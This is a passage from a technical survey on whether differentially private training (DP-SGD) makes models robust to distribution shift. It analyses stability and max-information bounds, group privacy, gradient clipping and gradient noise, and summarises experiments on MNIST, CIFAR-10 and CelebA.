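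The weighted score $w\varphi$ is always between 0 and $B$, so $w\varphi/B$ is between 0 and 1 and the theorem applies to it. Multiplying by $B$ shows that the average weighted training score predicts the average shifted score to within $B\eta$.

If a label shift raises the share of patients with a disease from 10% to 50%, each positive example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each negative example a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so $B = 5$. A model with a training error of 20% on positives and 4% on negatives has an overall training error of 5.6%, but a weighted training error of 12%. At ε = 0.1, where η is 0.05, the expected error after the shift is within 25 points of the expected weighted training error. At ε = 1 the margin is 231 points, which guarantees nothing because error rates can't exceed 100%.

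The factor of $B$ comes from using the theorem as a black box, and we can remove it by using the swap argument directly. The average weighted training score equals the average score on an example $z$ drawn from $D'$, for a model trained on $z$ and $n-1$ examples from $D$. If we replace $z$ in the training set with an example from $D$, $z$ becomes a fresh example from $D'$. This changes only one training example, so the average score changes by at most η. In the disease example, the margin shrinks to 5 points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1.

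Kulynych and colleagues prove that the same η also applies to each group separately, even a very small one, as long as the group appears in the training data. This is why reweighting can work with private training under a subpopulation shift.

With a large $B$, the estimate from one dataset can still be far off even when the average over many datasets is accurate. If a training set has 100 positives and 900 negatives, for example, half the weighted average depends on just 100 examples. The error on shifted data may also be high, even if it is predicted accurately.

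### Inputs unlike any in the training data

The derivation holds only if every kind of shifted example is possible under the training distribution. If a new scanner produces images darker than any the old one could, the density ratio is infinite for those images, and no reweighting of the training set can represent them.

The privacy guarantee allows almost any accuracy on data outside the range of the training data. Suppose a private model trained on X-rays from an old scanner labels images as ill or healthy, and is 90% accurate on images darker than any that scanner can produce. A rule could then reverse the model's answer on those darker images. If the rule takes its threshold from the scanner's manual rather than the training data, the new model has the same privacy guarantee. Its accuracy on the darker images falls to 10%, while its accuracy on the training data and on new images from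 the old scanner stays the same.

The extra rule doesn't use the training data, so it doesn't change the model's privacy guarantee either. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues rely on this general property, called closure under post-processing. Two models can therefore have the same ε, training accuracy and ordinary test accuracy, but differ by 80 points on images from the new scanner.

### Max-information bounds

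*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) gives a newer guarantee that applies to a single trained model. It uses approximate max-information, which measures how strongly a model depends on the particular dataset that trained it. If the max-information is κ, then any event involving the model and its training set has probability at most $e^{\kappa}p + \beta$, where $p$ is the event's probability if the dataset were redrawn independently of the model and β is a small allowance.

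For δ = 0 and $n$ independent training examples, they prove that

$$\kappa \le \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\log\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

The main term is a quarter of the size of the one in the classic result. They then convert κ into a limit on the model's true error $R$, given its training error $\hat R$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R \,\|\, R) \le \frac{\kappa + \log(4\sqrt{n}/\alpha)}{n},$$

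where kl measures the difference between two error rates and β is set to $\alpha/2$.

For a very large dataset, the right-hand side approaches $\varepsilon^2/8$, and a standard inequality limits the train-test gap to about $\varepsilon/4$. At ε = 1 this limit is 25 percentage points, compared with 46 from total-variation stability. The 25-point limit holds with high probability for one training run. As before, ε refers to replacing an example. The limit doesn't keep shrinking as the dataset grows, so Lampert and colleagues suggest that stronger privacy is a more promising route to a guarantee than more data alone. More data can still help indirectly, by allowing more noise without ruining the model.

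When δ is above zero, they show that κ can have a finite bound only if β is at least $n\delta$. A procedure that publishes one random training example with probability $n\delta$, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the privacy definition with ε = 0. For 95% confidence, β is 0.025, so on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images δ could be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the common choice of δ = 10⁻⁵, (ε, δ) alone would give no guarantee. Lampert and colleagues avoid this limit in their experiments by using Rényi differential privacy, which describes the privacy loss in more detail.

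The table shows their guarantees for networks trained with ordinary multi-pass DP-SGD, as averages over three runs, in percent.

| Dataset | Parameters | Training error | Guaranteed limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 16.4 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 million | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | 78.2 | 84.8 |

These guarantees are real and required no held-out data, but the networks are inaccurate because the noise that makes the guarantees strong also stops the networks from learning much. For comparison, random guessing on CIFAR-10 has an error of 90%, and the private LeNet in the corrupted-digits experiment had an error of only 3.5% on clean MNIST digits. That LeNet used a noise multiplier of 1.3, while Lampert and colleagues searched multipliers from 10 to 100.

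Max-information gives a better bound on the train-test gap, but it assumes that the fresh data comes from the training distribution, so it doesn't help bound the shift gap.

### What a limit on the shift gap needs

Any limit on the shift gap has to involve some distance between the training and shifted distributions. With total-variation distance, the limit is simple. For a score between 0 and 1, the average can't differ between $D$ and $D'$ by more than the distance between them, so

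$$\text{average total gap} \le \eta + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(D, D').$$

In the disease example, the share of positives rises by 40 points and the distance is 0.4, so the shift gap is at most 40 points for any model, private or not.

The distance is often too large to help. If a classifier can tell two hospitals' scans apart 95% of the time on an even mix, the total-variation distance between them is at least 0.9. This is true even if the classifier relies only on a logo in the corner that has no effect on the diagnosis.

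A different distance measures how far, on average, the inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, with the labels unchanged. If moving an input by one unit changes the model's loss by at most $L$, the average loss increases by at most $L$ times that distance. Private training could therefore help with this kind of shift if it lowered $L$.

But ε does not limit $L$. A procedure that ignores the data and picks very large random weights is perfectly private, yet its model can be extremely sensitive to its inputs. Bounding the shift gap requires limiting how much the model's output changes when its input changes, while privacy only limits how much the model changes when a training example changes.

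### Corrupted training data

Privacy does protect against a few bad training examples. If an attacker changes one record, the distribution over trained models barely moves when ε is small. If he changes $k$ records, we can apply the definition $k$ times in a row:

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(d_k)\in S] + \delta\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}),$$

where $d_k$ is the altered dataset. This is group privacy. For δ near zero, the model's expected accuracy on any fixed test set, including a shifted one, changes by at most $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{k\varepsilon}+1)$.

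The protection weakens quickly as more records change. At ε = 0.1, changing ten records can alter expected accuracy by up to 46 points. At ε = 1, changing five can alter it by up to 99 points, and the δ term is about 86 times as large as for one record. An attacker who controls 1% of a 10,000-example training set controls 100 records, and at ε = 1 group privacy offers no meaningful protection against changes to that many records.

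Robust statistics has the similar aim of finding estimates that hold up when part of the data is wrong. One example is the median, which hardly moves if someone adds a few extremely high incomes to a survey. Such estimates can also need less noise to make them private, because individual records have less influence on them. But robust statistics usually allows for a fixed fraction of bad data, whereas group privacy covers only a small number of records.

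Neither differential privacy nor group privacy protects a model against distribution shift in the data it receives later. Group privacy compares models trained on slightly different datasets, using the same test data. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the training set doesn't change, but every new image may differ from the images in it.

### Noise added to inputs

Differential privacy is also connected to robustness to small changes in a model's input, but here the noise is added to the input rather than during training. Suppose a system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The privacy definition can describe this system if we treat the image as the dataset and call two images neighbours when they differ by less than a chosen amount.

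Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. If the noisy process satisfies the definition with ε and δ, the most common label can't change for any neighbouring image as long as

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(p_A - \delta) > e^{\varepsilon}p_B + \delta.$$

For example, take ε = 0.5, δ = 0, $p_A$ = 0.8 and $p_B$ = 0.2. A small change to the image can lower the leading label's probability to 0.49 at worst and raise the other's to 0.33, so the answer stays the same. This guarantee, called certified robustness, covers every change of the allowed size, including one that an attacker designs.

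DP-SGD gives no such certificate. Its ε limits the effect of changes to the training set, so a model trained with a small ε can still change its answer when one pixel of an input changes. Even a method that does give the certificate covers only small changes to the image, and fog, a scanner that produces much darker images or a different group of patients can easily cause larger ones.

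## Gradient clipping as an explanation

A privacy guarantee does not limit the shift gap, so any effect of private training on robustness must come from what DP-SGD does to the model. Clipping is an obvious candidate because it controls how much the model learns from unusual examples.

A batch of ten examples might contain nine with gradients of length 0.5 in the same direction and one with a gradient of length 10 in the opposite direction. Without clipping, the summed gradient points in the single example's direction, because 10 is more than the other nine's total of 4.5. Clipping at C = 1 shortens the long gradient to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the sum now points in the direction of the nine.

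Whether this is an improvement depends on the tenth example. If it is a healthy patient's X-ray mislabelled as pneumonia, clipping has stopped an error from steering the model. But suppose that most pneumonia patients in the training set were X-rayed on a portable machine, and the model has started treating the machine's marker as a sign of pneumonia. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but may fail elsewhere, is called a shortcut. If the tenth example is a pneumonia patient X-rayed on an ordinary machine, it contradicts the shortcut, and clipping has kept the model relying on the shortcut. Clipping depends only on a gradient's length, so it shrinks the gradient in both cases.

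In ordinary training, engineers usually average the gradients first and then clip the average, shortening it if it is too long, which helps keep training stable. In the batch above, the average has length 0.55 and points in the single example's direction. Shortening it doesn't change its direction, so the update still goes the single example's way. Under DP-SGD it doesn't, because the clipping comes before the averaging, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes.

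### Clipping as a change of loss

For a linear classifier, clipping an example's gradient has the same effect as replacing the loss with one that grows more slowly on examples the model fits badly. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proves this for training on one example at a time. DP-SGD clips every example separately, so the result applies to its clipping step at any batch size. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves a similar result for a broad family of linear models.

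Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label (1 or −1) and $\theta$ the parameters. The margin $z = y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The usual logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient has length $\lVert x\rVert(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Clipping takes effect when $1-p$ exceeds $\tau = C/\lVert x\rVert$. Beyond that point the gradient always has length $C$, so the loss becomes a straight line:

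$$\ell_\tau(z) = \begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-z}) & \text{if } 1-p \le \tau,\\ -\log(1-\tau) + \tau\,(z_0 - z) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad z_0 = \log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}.$$

With $C = 1$ and an input of length 5, τ is 0.2, so clipping starts when the model gives the correct label a probability below 80%. An example that the model gets right with 79% confidence then has a gradient of the same size as one that it gets badly wrong. At a margin of −5, where the model is more than 99% sure of the wrong label, the standard loss is 5.0 and the clipped loss is 1.5.

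Statisticians use the same idea in robust regression. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so an outlier has less influence on the fit. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) notes that clipping turns squared-error regression into regression with exactly this loss, which switches from squared to linear growth at an error of $C/\lVert x\rVert$. An error of a given size is more likely to trigger clipping when the input is large.

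Deep networks generally have no such exact equivalence, because a gradient's length also depends on the current parameters of every layer. Clipping still limits the length of each example's gradient to $C$.

### What clipping should do under shift

The effect of a training step on new data depends on how closely the gradient used for the step aligns with the gradient on the new data. If $u$ is the average gradient used for the step, $g'$ is the average gradient on the new data, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the loss on the new data changes by about $-\eta\, g'^{\top}u$. The table shows this change for the ten-example batch in units of the learning rate, where negative numbers are improvements.

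| Tenth example | Share of similar examples in new data | Without clipping | Clipped at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | None | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| Correct but rare | 10% | −0.30 | +0.19 |
| Correct but rare | 50% | −2.61 | +1.66 |

Clipping should therefore help when the outliers are errors and hurt when they are genuine, and the harm should grow if a shift makes genuine outliers more common. Without clipping, examples like the tenth outweigh the rest once they make up about 5% of the training data, compared with a third when gradients are clipped.

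This argument leaves unclear how clipping would affect robustness to fog or a new scanner, because the training data contains no examples of these changes. Clipping could still affect robustness by changing which features the model learns, but we can't tell whether those features will remain predictive after the shift just from the fact that clipping limits the influence of outliers.

These predictions also apply only to a single step. As the model learns the nine ordinary examples, their gradients shrink, and once each is shorter than about 0.11, the outlier's clipped gradient outweighs theirs combined. A large network trained for long enough may therefore learn the outlier anyway, whether it is an error or a rare case.

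A simpler model may be unable to fit every example, and then clipping can change where training ends. Suppose nine gradients of length 0.5 balance one of length 4.5. Standard training would stop there, but clipping at 1 shortens the long gradient, so the model moves further towards fitting the other nine examples. More data won't correct this bias if the proportions stay the same. In simulations, *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) found that clipped linear regression approached the right answer as the dataset grew, while clipped logistic regression kept a bias that didn't shrink. Linear regression probably avoided this bias because its errors were symmetric, so clipping reduced the gradients in opposite directions by about the same amount.

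Clipping bias may be smaller in practice than the worst case suggests. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) points out that DP-SGD often works well even with a small clipping threshold, although earlier theory suggested that a small threshold would cause a large bias.

### When the outliers are errors

Menon and colleagues tested whether clipping protects a model from wrong labels in its training data. They replaced a share of the training labels at random and measured percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images. They compared whole-batch clipping, at a threshold of 0.1, with a loss that levels off on badly fitted examples.

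| Dataset | Training method | No wrong labels | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.7 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| MNIST | Whole-batch clipping | 98.6 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 88.9 |
| MNIST | Levelling-off loss | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.4 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole-batch clipping | 88.3 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Levelling-off loss | 91.6 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 |
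| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 66.6 | 49.7 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whole-batch clipping | 28.8 | 20.6 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Levelling-off loss | 66.2 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 18.5 |

Clipping beat standard training in only two of the nine comparisons with wrong labels, and by less than four points each time. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell less with clipping as wrong labels increased, but it also started much lower.

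These results don't settle what DP-SGD's clipping does, because shortening the average gradient can't reduce one example's share of it. The theory applies more directly. Menon and colleagues prove that for any clipping threshold, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but on which random label errors make the best classifier under the clipped loss no better than guessing. They treat inputs as having equal length, in which case per-example clipping produces exactly this loss. In their simulation on 1,000 points with 45% of the labels flipped, the logistic loss and its clipped version both did badly, while the levelling-off loss often led to nearly perfect classification.

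The ten-example batch suggests why clipping gives so little protection. Even after clipping, the mislabelled example has twice as much influence on the update as any of the other nine. The clipped loss grows more slowly than the standard one but keeps growing, so a model can still reduce it by fitting the wrong labels. With the levelling-off loss, an example's influence shrinks towards zero as the model assigns its label a lower probability.

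Other researchers have also succeeded by limiting the loss itself. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits a model's raw scores, which bounds the loss. On CIFAR-10, with label errors that depended on the image, this raised accuracy from 68.4% to 86.6%. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) likewise recommends clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities instead of the parameters. But a method that ignores examples the model gets badly wrong could also ignore a rare group, so it may be riskier than ordinary clipping when the outliers are genuine.

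Menon and colleagues caution that their theorem describes a worst case, and that the outcome may be less severe with real data and deep networks. Per-example clipping can also improve ordinary training. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) reports that it outperformed both momentum-based training and standard clipping for an AlexNet network on CIFAR-100, even after allowing for the extra computing time. Nobile and Grohs designed the method for cases where a few gradients are extremely long. Their result makes it less likely that per-example clipping always damages a model, but it concerns training performance on one dataset, not resistance to wrong labels or distribution shift.

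### When the outliers are a rare group

The evidence for the predicted harm is stronger. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of eights in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of every other digit. They then trained with clipping, noise, both or neither, using C = 1 and noise of 0.8. Training with both gave an ε of 6.23. The table gives accuracy on eights, in percent.

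| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 97 | 93 |
| With clipping | 93 | 77 |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy by 4 points. Together they lowered it by 20 points, more than the 8-point sum of their separate effects. Accuracy on twos, which were still common, fell only from 99% to 98%.

The gradients help to explain this. Early in standard training, the average gradient for the eights had a length of 12, while those for the common digits were below 3. After ten passes through the data, all of them were below 1. With clipping alone, the average gradient for the eights started at 116, measured before clipping, and took 50 passes to fall below 20. The network was still learning the eights, but slowly, as expected from the argument about long training. With noise alone, the eights' gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise. With both, clipping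 shortened these gradients so much that the noise could outweigh them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, so the sum of their clipped gradients had a length of at most about 3.

Importance sampling, which helped private training on CelebA, works around the cap by including rare examples in batches more often. Giving more weight to the loss on a rare example would do little, because clipping would cut its gradient back to $C$.

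Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in other private models, though these were trained with both clipping and noise. One experiment classified the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make the task easier, they added an emoji indicating both the sentiment and the dialect to 90% of the tweets. The private models learned the common dialect almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy than the standard model did on the rare one. A single emoji was enough to classify most of the tweets, so complicated language can't fully explain this failure.

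Their language model also shows that clipping might help under some shifts. They trained it on posts by 80,000 Reddit users and clipped each user's update to the model instead of each example's gradient. The private and standard models had similar overall accuracy, a little over 18% at predicting the next word. The private models were less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words but much more accurate for users with very small vocabularies. Simple posts produce short updates, which clipping doesn't shrink. A shift towards users who write such posts would favour the private models, although these users' posts consisted largely of symbols that were trivial to predict. Clipping may explain much of the difference, because the noise was only about 1% of the clipping limit in each direction, but even weak noise adds up over 10 million parameters and could also have contributed.

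Rarity alone doesn't determine which groups lose accuracy under private training. In a wildlife experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare. The lengths of a group's gradients also matter, as in Xu's analysis, and so do their directions.

### How clipping turns the average gradient

Clipping can shorten the average gradient, change its direction, or both. A shorter gradient only slows training, and a higher learning rate can make up for it. A change of direction is more serious, and in the ten-example batch clipping reverses the direction. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two effects by training two models without noise. One took steps with the original direction but the clipped length, and the other took steps with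 the clipped direction but the original length. The paper also reports training on MNIST with about 500 eights.

| Effect of clipping that remains | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights | Loss on twos | Loss on eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.076 | 0.518 |

The change of direction was much more harmful, especially for the eights. The losses in the first row are too low to come from the same images as the accuracies, since every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69. They probably come from the training set. If so, the first model fitted its few eights almost perfectly, while the second failed to learn even the eights it was trained on.

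To avoid the change of direction, Esipova and colleagues used global scaling. This method multiplies every gradient by the same factor, $C/Z$, where $Z$ is meant to exceed the length of any gradient in the batch. With $C = 1$ and $Z = 10$, the nine ordinary gradients in the ten-example batch have length 0.05 and the opposing outlier has length 1, so the outlier outweighs them by the same ratio as before clipping. But the ordinary gradients are now ten times shorter, and the noise is just as large.

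The original version of global scaling discards gradients longer than $Z$. Esipova and colleagues' adaptive version clips them to $C$ instead and adjusts $Z$ during training. They also tested a method from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) that adjusts clipping separately for each group. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, in percent. The CelebA task was to predict gender, and few of the people, and especially few of the women, wore glasses.

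| Method | MNIST, twos | MNIST, eights | CelebA, no glasses | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| DP-SGD, group-adjusted clipping | 89.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| DP-SGD, global scaling | 90.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| DP-SGD, adaptive global scaling | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

All the private methods had nearly the same ε, about 5.9 on MNIST and 2.5 on CelebA. Adaptive global scaling recovered 39 of the 58 points that DP-SGD lost on the eights in MNIST, and about two thirds of its loss on people with glasses in CelebA. If the researchers tuned the methods equally well, most of the harm to these groups came from the way DP-SGD clips gradients, combined with noise.

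The size of the harm is much less certain than its direction. DP-SGD reached 77% accuracy on eights in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment but only 26% here, though ε and the number of eights were similar. The standard models also differed, reaching 97% and 84%, so the networks and training settings clearly mattered a lot.

### Isolating clipping

The two MNIST experiments tested clipping without noise under a simple label shift. Eights made up about 1% of the training images but about 10% of the standard test set. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, clipping alone reduced accuracy on eights by 4 percentage points, so it would lower overall accuracy more as eights became more common. Esipova and colleagues' runs show that clipping probably causes this drop by changing the gradient's direction.

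Direct evidence about clipping and shortcuts is harder to find. Results on CelebA come close, because blond men contradict the shortcut that men aren't blond, but the private models in those tests were trained with noise as well as clipping. The private models that Tursynbek and colleagues tested on corrupted digits were also trained with both, so neither set of results isolates the effect of clipping.

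A better experiment could start with hair colour in CelebA. Researchers would train models with neither clipping nor noise, with each alone, and with both. They would add a noiseless model with global scaling, to test the effect of direction, and one with whole-batch clipping. They would vary the clipping threshold $C$ from a value that affects almost no examples to one that shortens nearly every gradient. DP-SGD's noise normally grows with $C$, so they would have to hold the noise fixed. They would also need to tune the learning rate for each threshold, repeat every run several times, and record how often each group's gradients exceed the threshold.

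The researchers would test each model on the original mix of faces, a mix with many more blond men, and foggy or brightened versions of the same photographs. Comparing models with the same accuracy on the original photographs would show whether clipping did more than slow down learning. They could then repeat the training with a tenth of the labels flipped at random.

If clipping works by limiting the influence of outliers, the clipping-only model should do better than standard training when labels are wrong, and worse on blond men when labels are correct. Global scaling should remove both effects, since it preserves every outlier's influence. If the clipping-only model also did much worse on foggy photographs, clipping would be a cause of that too, but its limit on outliers wouldn't explain why. The runs with flipped labels would show whether any value of $C$ can limit the damage from wrong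 labels without making the model worse on blond men.

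## Gradient noise as an explanation

Clipping can explain much of the harm that private training does to rare groups, but it gives little reason to expect a private model to be more robust to distribution shift. The Gaussian noise that DP-SGD adds at every step is a more plausible source of robustness. Hansen and colleagues attribute their group DRO results to this noise acting as a regulariser.

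### The flat-minimum argument

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Moving one weight a distance $x$ from a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$. For a whole network, the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. The network's sharpness is the largest of these curvatures.

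Suppose we move all the weights $\theta$ by a random vector $\xi$ whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. To second order, the new loss is

$$L(\theta+\xi) \approx L(\theta) + \xi^\top\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^\top H\xi.$$

The middle term averages to zero, so the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta+\xi) \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

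where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures. Minimising the average loss under random perturbations therefore means paying a penalty for curvature. With $\tau = 0.05$, a minimum with loss 0.10 and total curvature 100 has an average loss of 0.225, while one with loss 0.12 and total curvature 10 averages about 0.133. The flatter minimum wins even though its own loss is higher.

DP-SGD resembles this procedure because the weights always carry noise from earlier steps, so it computes each gradient at a randomly displaced point.

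Flatness could then help under shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) gives the usual intuition that new data move the loss surface sideways. If the minimum moves by 0.1, the loss at the old weights rises by 0.5 when the curvature is 100 but by 0.05 when it is 10. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also plotted the loss of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixel noise, and found that the trained network's loss changed less than the loss at randomly chosen points nearby. That is weak evidence that flatness helps, because they didn't compare the network with one at a sharper minimum.

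### Doubts about flatness

Two networks can make identical predictions and have very different sharpness. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, we can multiply the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10. The outputs stay the same on both familiar and shifted data, but the curvature falls by a factor of 100 for the first layer's weights and rises by a factor of 100 for the second's. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine robustness. It might still help predict robustness among networks that started from similar weights, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large imbalance between layers.

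The sideways-shift picture also assumes that a change in the data moves flat and sharp minima equally far. In a flat direction, the training data hardly constrain the weight, so the best weight for new data could be much further away. A minimum with a tenth of the curvature loses its advantage if it moves 3.2 times as far.

Some methods look for flat minima deliberately. *Randomized Sharpness-Aware Training for Boosting Computational Efficiency in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the objective of sharpness-aware minimisation as

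$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights. Around a minimum, this penalises the steepest direction. A random perturbation of the same length penalises only the average curvature. In a network with a million weights, where ten directions have curvature 100 and the rest have almost none, the random penalty is about 100,000 times smaller. Good results from sharpness-aware training therefore wouldn't show that privacy noise has the same effect.

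### Sharpness under private training

It is unclear whether private training finds flatter minima in practice. In *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, Hussain and Fang (2025) tracked sharpness in a small fully connected network as it trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used the whole training set at every step, clipped gradients at $C = 3$ and set ε to 16, 32 or 64.

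More noise consistently led to lower sharpness. But with the largest step size, sharpness under private gradient descent levelled off at or above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient descent becomes unstable on a simple quadratic at this sharpness, and standard training tends to stay near it. With smaller step sizes, the private networks were flatter than the standard ones, though in most of those runs their sharpness was still rising slowly after 5,000 passes over the data.

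Sharpness normally rises as a network learns, so a private network can look flatter just because it has learned less. Hussain and Fang raise this possibility, and suggest that longer training might produce the sharper private solutions that other researchers have found. Comparing networks at the same training loss would help show whether this explains the difference. Their experiments didn't include shifted data, or noise without clipping.

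They also describe 2023 work by Park and colleagues and by Yifan Shi and colleagues that adds sharpness-aware minimisation to private training. This technique can use more of the privacy budget and more computing time, so researchers would have little reason to use it if privacy noise already led reliably to flat minima.

### Noise-only training

Kulynych and colleagues tested noise more directly. They left out clipping and combined gradient noise with importance sampling, importance weighting and group DRO. They compared each noisy method with its ℓ2-regularised version and tuned both the same way. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of each noisy method in percent, with the difference from the ℓ2 version in brackets.

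| Method with noise | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 84.9 (+2.5) | 85.5 (−0.3) | 71.0 (+0.4) | 71.9 (+7.6) | 70.8 (+0.4) |
| Importance weighting | 88.5 (−0.5) | 88.5 (+2.0) | 70.9 (+3.3) | 69.9 (+4.2) | 69.7 (+1.6) |
| Group DRO | 83.3 (−1.2) | 87.5 (+2.3) | 56.4 (−10.9) | 71.3 (+4.0) | 78.0 (+2.1) |

Noise did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, with a median gain of 2 points. The gain on CivilComments is fairly large and holds for all three methods. The worst result is for group DRO on iNaturalist, where noise lowered the score by almost 11 points.

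Tuning could produce differences of this size. Kulynych and colleagues also report that Idrissi and colleagues got 86.9% on CelebA, 69.9% on CivilComments and 78.0% on MNLI from group DRO with ℓ2 regularisation. These figures are 2 to 3 points higher than Kulynych and colleagues' own results with the same method. Compared with this stronger baseline, group DRO with noise is 3.6 points lower on CelebA, 1.4 points higher on CivilComments and level on MNLI.

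On iNaturalist, importance sampling reached 71.0% with noise alone, but only 51.4% with DP-SGD. This supports the earlier suspicion that noise did not cause DP-SGD's lower result.

Every noisy method in the table also gives rare groups more weight. The comparison doesn't include standard training with noise and no reweighting. It therefore supports using noise instead of ℓ2 to regularise reweighting, but doesn't show that noise alone protects against shift.

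Kulynych and colleagues also added gradient noise to adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. Such networks often overfit to the attacks they train on. On CIFAR-10 without gradient noise, accuracy was about 30 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Every amount of noise they tried cut this gap to less than 10 points, but larger amounts also lowered accuracy on the attacked test images. With $\sigma = 5 \times 10^{-4}$, the network had a small gap and higher test accuracy than without noise, and it did about as well as one trained with early stopping.

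The attack alters the training and test images in the same way, so the gap in this experiment is a train-test gap. Reducing it is useful, but that isn't evidence of how the network would handle a change that was absent from training.

### When noise beats plain gradient descent

Noise can also help a network learn the right feature in the first place. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, prove this for a two-layer network and an artificial dataset much like Xu's, with one informative patch and one random patch in each input. The informative patch is a fixed signal $\mu$, whose sign gives the class, and the random patch has a typical length of $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a patch. The ratio

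$$R = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}$$

measures how strong the signal is. The network's activation function grows like $z^q$ for small responses $z$, with $q$ at least 3, and in a straight line for larger ones. The noisy version of training adds Gaussian noise to the gradient of the full dataset but doesn't clip.

The result holds when $1/R$ is between roughly $n^{1/q}$ and $\sqrt{n}/C$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a large constant unrelated to clipping. $1/R$ also has a second upper limit, which depends on $d$ and the number of filters. In this range, plain gradient descent drives the training loss towards zero by memorising the random patches. Its test loss stays at 0.1 or more throughout the period the theorem covers, and its test error is at least 11% during the later part. Noisy gradient descent can also reach a very low training loss and, with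 early stopping, can classify new examples well while providing a meaningful privacy guarantee.

We can guess why noise helps from the two ends of the range. All $n$ examples push a filter towards the signal, but only one pushes it towards any particular random patch. While a filter's responses are small, the curved part of the activation function favours whichever patch already gets the larger response, and a rough calculation shows that the filters memorise the random patches if $1/R$ is above about $n^{1/q}$. On the straight part, it no longer matters which response is larger, and the filters learn the signal if $1/R$ is below about $\sqrt{n}$. Gradient noise may therefore help by pushing the filters onto the straight part before they have memorised the random patches. If so, larger starting weights might have the same effect without noise. The proof that plain gradient descent fails doesn't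 rule this out, because it assumes small starting weights.

Early stopping matters for privacy because every noisy step uses up some of the privacy budget. Plain gradient descent has a test loss of at least 0.1 from the first step onward, so stopping early can't bring its loss below that. The theorem still doesn't quite rule out an accurate early-stopped model, because a classifier can have a loss of 0.1 and make very few errors, and the 11% limit doesn't apply to the first part of training.

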